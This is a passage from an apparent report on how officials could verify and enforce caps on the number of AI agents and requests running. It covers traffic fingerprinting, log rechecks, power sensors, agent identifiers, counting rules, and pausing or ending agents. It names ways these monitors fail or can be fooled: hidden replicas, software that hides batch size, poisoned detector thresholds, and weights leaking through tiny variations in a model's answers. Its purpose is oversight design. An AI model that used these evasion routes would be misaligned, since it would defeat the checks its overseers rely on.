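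A signature shows that nobody has changed a record since the gateway made it, but not that the gateway recorded every request. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check for missing requests. A device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would hash all the traffic. The inspector could later pick any hash and demand the matching data, which a secure facility would check without showing it to the inspector. Optical splitters would let each side watch what the other side's equipment sends, so neither would have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

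The device is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, far below the 100 gigabits per second of a typical link, though existing equipment does similar jobs at high speed. They also estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits per second undetected through small variations in the model's answers, enough to smuggle out a terabyte of weights in under three days.

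For an instance cap, such a record would reveal requests that entered the data centre but never appeared in the log. It would not reveal agents that the company started inside the data centre and that communicated only with one another, or anything at an undeclared site.

### Running some requests again

An inspector can test whether a log is accurate by rerunning a sample of the work it records. This is difficult because the software picks tokens partly at random and machines round numbers slightly differently, so the results may not match even when the log is accurate.

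*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first problem by giving the provider and the inspector the same random numbers. Over 98% of tokens then match, and the inspector measures how far the rest are from what the declared model would have written. In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish the declared model almost perfectly from a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight. The method adds no overhead for the provider. It was less reliable at detecting very small changes, such as a slight increase in randomness on the largest model, when the inspector's hardware differed from the provider's.

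This would close one loophole in a replica cap, because a company couldn't secretly compress its weights to make room for more contexts. An older method, *TOPLOC* (2025), compares compact records of the model's internal activity, but Karvonen and colleagues report that its single fixed threshold fails to detect changes as small as compression. Mathematical proofs that reveal nothing about the input would give stronger guarantees, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 23 days of preparation and then 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer.

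Rounding differences can also help the inspector. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that these differences aren't random on most current serving software. The order in which a GPU adds up a long list of numbers affects the last digits of the result, and that order depends on the hardware, the software and the batch size. An inspector who knows the hardware and software can therefore check whether the provider reported the right batch size, which is close to directly checking the number of requests in flight.

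Suppose an official orders the hypothetical deployment to cut its requests in flight from 800 to 400, but the company keeps 80 in every batch and writes 40 in the log. Every answer would carry traces of the larger batch, so a handful of samples would probably expose the lie. If the company misreported only 0.1% of its records, 3,200 samples would have a 96% chance of including at least one false record.

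Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests a day, each 6,000 tokens long, would keep about three server processors busy for a model with 100 billion active weights. Imitating a GPU's exact rounding would raise that at least tenfold, which is still little computing power. His software reproduced parts of a 4-billion-weight model exactly on four types of Nvidia GPU. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, and most leading models are of this type.

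The check does not always work. Neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results, and when the model was reading prompts, batch size left no trace above about 4,000 tokens. Some providers, including DeepSeek for its V4 model, use software designed to give the same answer at any batch size, which removes the evidence. Cankaya suggests that rules could require providers to use software that leaves the trace. Even then, a company could put its extra requests on a separate, unrecorded replica, where they wouldn't affect any recorded answer. Finding that replica requires accounting for the chips.

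### Sensors and limits in hardware

A sensor on a chip's power supply can show what kind of work the chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the supply of one H200, a recent Nvidia GPU, and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, serving and training. He trained a detector only on the permitted work, idling and serving, to flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. When he hid 188 bursts of training among ordinary requests, the detector found them all, typically within 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

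One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the same rate held, the hypothetical deployment's 80 accelerators would produce about nine false alarms an hour. Kimpson reports that in earlier studies, detectors trained on examples of forbidden work were 97% to 98% accurate in ordinary conditions. They caught as little as 43% of that work when it was disguised in certain ways they hadn't seen in training.

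An operator could also corrupt Kimpson's detector by doing forbidden work while the inspector records examples of permitted work. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one disguised training run, with no false alarms to warn the inspector.

An instance cap mostly limits serving, which Kimpson treats as permitted, so the sensor wouldn't count requests or agents. But it might show whether a closed replica is really idle. When Kimpson gave the detector examples of a chip writing answers but none of an idle chip, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Writing answers and idling evidently produce very different signals. He used one chip and a tiny model, so the method would need testing on the large groups of chips that serve commercial models.

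Other proposals would build limits into the chips. Besides metered licences, Aguirre's chapter for Keep the Future Human suggests giving each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to, which the hardware would enforce. If the list allowed groups of eight, a company couldn't get around a replica cap by building one enormous replica. It could still run thousands of agents on many small groups, and those agents could exchange messages through ordinary servers. Chips could also confirm their location and shut down if somebody moved them. Aguirre argues that current chips have the features needed for a first version. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about technical checks in general. They expect determined countries could get around such checks until researchers solve many problems.

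They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews much closer to ready, although it isn't clear how well these would work if staff are loyal to the company. For a cap that starts tomorrow and lasts two weeks, these methods may be the only independent checks besides counting chips and reading the company's logs. A company secretly running twice the permitted number of agents would presumably need several engineers to keep quiet about it.

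### Agent identifiers and registries

None of these checks reliably counts agents when customers run the harness, but identifiers might. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested that governments could use statistics based on agent identifiers to see how much agents operate in high-risk settings. Later that year, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) worked out what an identifier would refer to in *IDs for AI Systems*. They define an instance as a context window together with the user who started it, which is roughly one chat session. Regenerating an answer creates a new instance.

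Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance a unique code that carries information such as safety certificates, past incidents and links to any instances that created it. The links matter most for a cap, because an operator could follow them from a subagent to its root. The researchers also note that somebody can alter an identifier in transit, invent a false one or attach a genuine one to a different instance. Digital signatures help with the first two problems, but the third also requires proof that a particular output came from a particular instance.

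Later proposals apply the idea to agents that multiply. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) would give every copy, fork and subagent, even one that lasts a few seconds, a new identifier and a verifiable link to its parent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* explains why OAuth tokens and internet addresses can't do this. An OAuth token, the standard way to let a program use someone's account, works for one service and doesn't connect a subagent to the agent that started it. Internet addresses change, and several users can share one.

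*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one provider's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. Local identifiers would be enough for a cap at one company, but a cap across several would need global ones, because otherwise the same customer could use a full allowance at each. None of these academic proposals reports a trial of identifiers for enforcing a cap.

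A registry of identifiers would also have to remove agents that have finished, or it would count every agent that ever ran. Each identifier could expire unless the harness renews it, say every ten minutes. With 1,000 agents, the registry would handle fewer than two renewals per second, and a finished agent would stay in the count for at most ten minutes. To enforce a cap, the registry would stop issuing identifiers at the limit, and the provider's gateway would refuse any agent without a valid one.

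The last step is difficult because few agents identify themselves today. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their index don't tell users or third parties by default that they are AI. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, in which services would still admit instances without identifiers, so a registry would give a minimum count rather than a total. Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption of their registry for A-corps wouldn't be enough. But compulsory identifiers could expose what people use agents for and make it harder for whistleblowers to stay anonymous.

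### Counting what inspectors can see

If nobody can count the thing that matters, an official can use an attribution rule, which assigns a fixed number to something visible. For example, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, in force from 2011 to February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. Each side declared how many warheads were actually on its missiles, and the other side could inspect a sample. But Article III counted every deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry. Air forces don't normally keep nuclear weapons loaded on bombers, so inspectors would usually have found nothing to count. An American B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so 50 B-52s would have counted as 50 warheads although they could carry 1,000.

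The first START treaty, signed in 1991, instead counted each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads. Counting a bomber as one warhead or as ten did not accurately measure what it could carry. But both numbers were easy to verify, because each side could count the other's bombers and neither side could change its total by moving weapons overnight.

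Software companies have a similar problem, since they can't watch how much each customer uses a program. Microsoft licenses its SQL Server database by the processor core, with a minimum of four cores per processor, however little work the database does. It also sells licences by the user or device. Customers could save money by having hundreds of employees share one connection, so under Microsoft's product terms, pooling connections doesn't reduce the number of licences needed. Oracle's licence definitions require customers to count users at the front end of any pooling software, before the connections merge.

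Officials enforcing an AI cap could use both ideas. They could count every replica as if its batch were full, or every root agent as if it had started all its permitted subagents. Under the pooling rule, when a harness sends many agents' requests through one account, officials would count the agents whose requests enter the harness rather than the single stream of requests that comes out.

The table applies these rules to the hypothetical deployment, which has 800 requests in flight and 1,000 agents. A replica's memory holds at most 305 contexts of 5,000 tokens. The official wants no more than 400 requests or 500 agents.

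| What inspectors count | Fixed value for each | Total under the rule | Actual number | Allowed under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas, at the memory limit | 305 requests | 3,050 | 800 | 1 replica |
| Replicas, with a batch limit of 80 | 80 requests | 800 | 800 | 5 replicas |
| Root agents, with up to 20 subagents | 21 agents | 2,100 | 1,000 | 23 roots |
| Root agents, with up to 9 subagents | 10 agents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 roots |

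Counting each replica as if it were running as many requests as its memory allows overstates the number of requests almost fourfold. To be sure of staying below 400 requests, the company could keep only one replica. That replica would run a full batch of 305 requests instead of 80 and produce about 6,900 tokens per second, down from 40,000 for the whole deployment, so output would fall by 83% instead of the intended half. If root agents were counted instead, the company could keep 23 of them, and if each had nine subagents as before, only 230 agents would remain. An agent that works alone would still count as 21 agents.

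In return, the company gains nothing by packing more requests into each replica or starting more subagents between inspections, because the rule has already counted them. The company also has a reason to accept lower limits. If it sets each replica's maximum batch to 80 and lets inspectors check the setting, it can keep five replicas running as fast as before and retain exactly half its output. Cankaya's recomputation could catch a company that raised the maximum again, except where batch size leaves no trace. The harness would have to enforce a lower limit on root agents, and an inspector would need access to the harness to check it.

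The fixed value has to suit the length of the model's contexts and the size of its replicas. In an emergency, it is probably better to set the value too high than too low. A low value, like the one New START assigns to bombers, encourages people to rely on whatever the rule undercounts. A cap that counts only root agents similarly encourages larger trees of agents.

### Refusing, pausing and ending work

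Once an official has set a limit below the current number of agents, the company has to get down to it.

| Measure | How quickly the number falls | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new runs | Minutes to days, depending on how long runs last | Work that people wanted to start |
| Pause running agents | Seconds to minutes | Time, and logins or connections that expire |
| End running agents | Seconds | Unsaved work, and possibly evidence |

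Refusing new runs does the least damage because it doesn't interrupt work in progress, but it may be too slow. Suppose the company starts no new agents or subagents and the existing 1,000 finish at random times. If runs last ten minutes on average, the number falls to 500 in about seven minutes. If they average a day, it takes about 17 hours. Refusing individual requests works within seconds, but it effectively pauses running agents because they can't take their next step.

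Pausing takes little computing. The harness saves each agent's text, and the replicas can discard the caches. To restart all 1,000 agents, the deployment would have to reprocess 5 million tokens, which takes about a minute if its chips are A100s working at half their rated speed.

The larger losses from stopping an agent occur outside the model. If an agent paying 200 invoices stops after the bank has accepted a payment but before the agent has recorded it, whoever takes over may pay the same invoice twice. An agent moving a clinic's appointments to a new system could leave half of them in each. Letting every agent finish its current action before pausing would prevent some of these problems, and careful designers also make actions safe to repeat. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that agent channels could have rules for undoing unintended actions, which would also help after a sudden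 stop.

If an agent is suspected of an attack, the company would have to stop it at once, even mid-task. It would also have to cut the agent's network access and logins, because pausing the harness doesn't stop a program the agent has already started elsewhere. Saving the agent's state before ending the run would preserve evidence, which the Hugging Face investigators sometimes lacked.

The company can stop a tree of agents more safely by first blocking new subagents, then pausing or ending the whole tree together. If it pauses a subagent but leaves the parent running, the parent may treat the subagent as failed and start another. If it ends only the parent, the subagents might keep running with no parent to receive their results.

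The order must also specify which agents to stop. Stopping the newest first wastes the least work, but an attack that began hours ago would continue. Choosing at random treats customers more evenly and makes it harder to protect particular agents by starting them early. Once investigators have identified suspicious agents, the company can stop those and let others resume. It should probably do this gradually, since a thousand agents restarting at once would overload the service.

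### Getting around the cap

People who want to keep their agents running can try to disguise them, spread them over several accounts or move them to another provider.

Relabelling works best when an order treats similar activities differently, for example by limiting agents but not chats. Officials can reduce the temptation to relabel by defining units according to what they do. A run that acts through tools would then count as an agent whatever the customer calls it, although the provider sometimes can't see the tools.

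Customers can get around a per-customer limit by opening several accounts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes linking agents to a verified person or company, as a licence plate links a car to its owner, so that all of an owner's accounts count toward one limit. The link could stay private unless investigators need it. People using stolen or borrowed identities would still evade the limit. A single limit on the provider's total would work regardless of the number of accounts, but a customer with many accounts could still take more than a fair share of the allowed instances.

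Moving to another provider is the hardest of the three to prevent, and it may be legal if the order covers only one company. Unless the limit is meant to guard against a fault in one model's weights, the move only changes who could count the work. Several large providers could share a limit, but they would need common definitions and a way to recognise the same customer at each. The customer could still switch to an open model on private hardware, where the official would again have little to count except chips.
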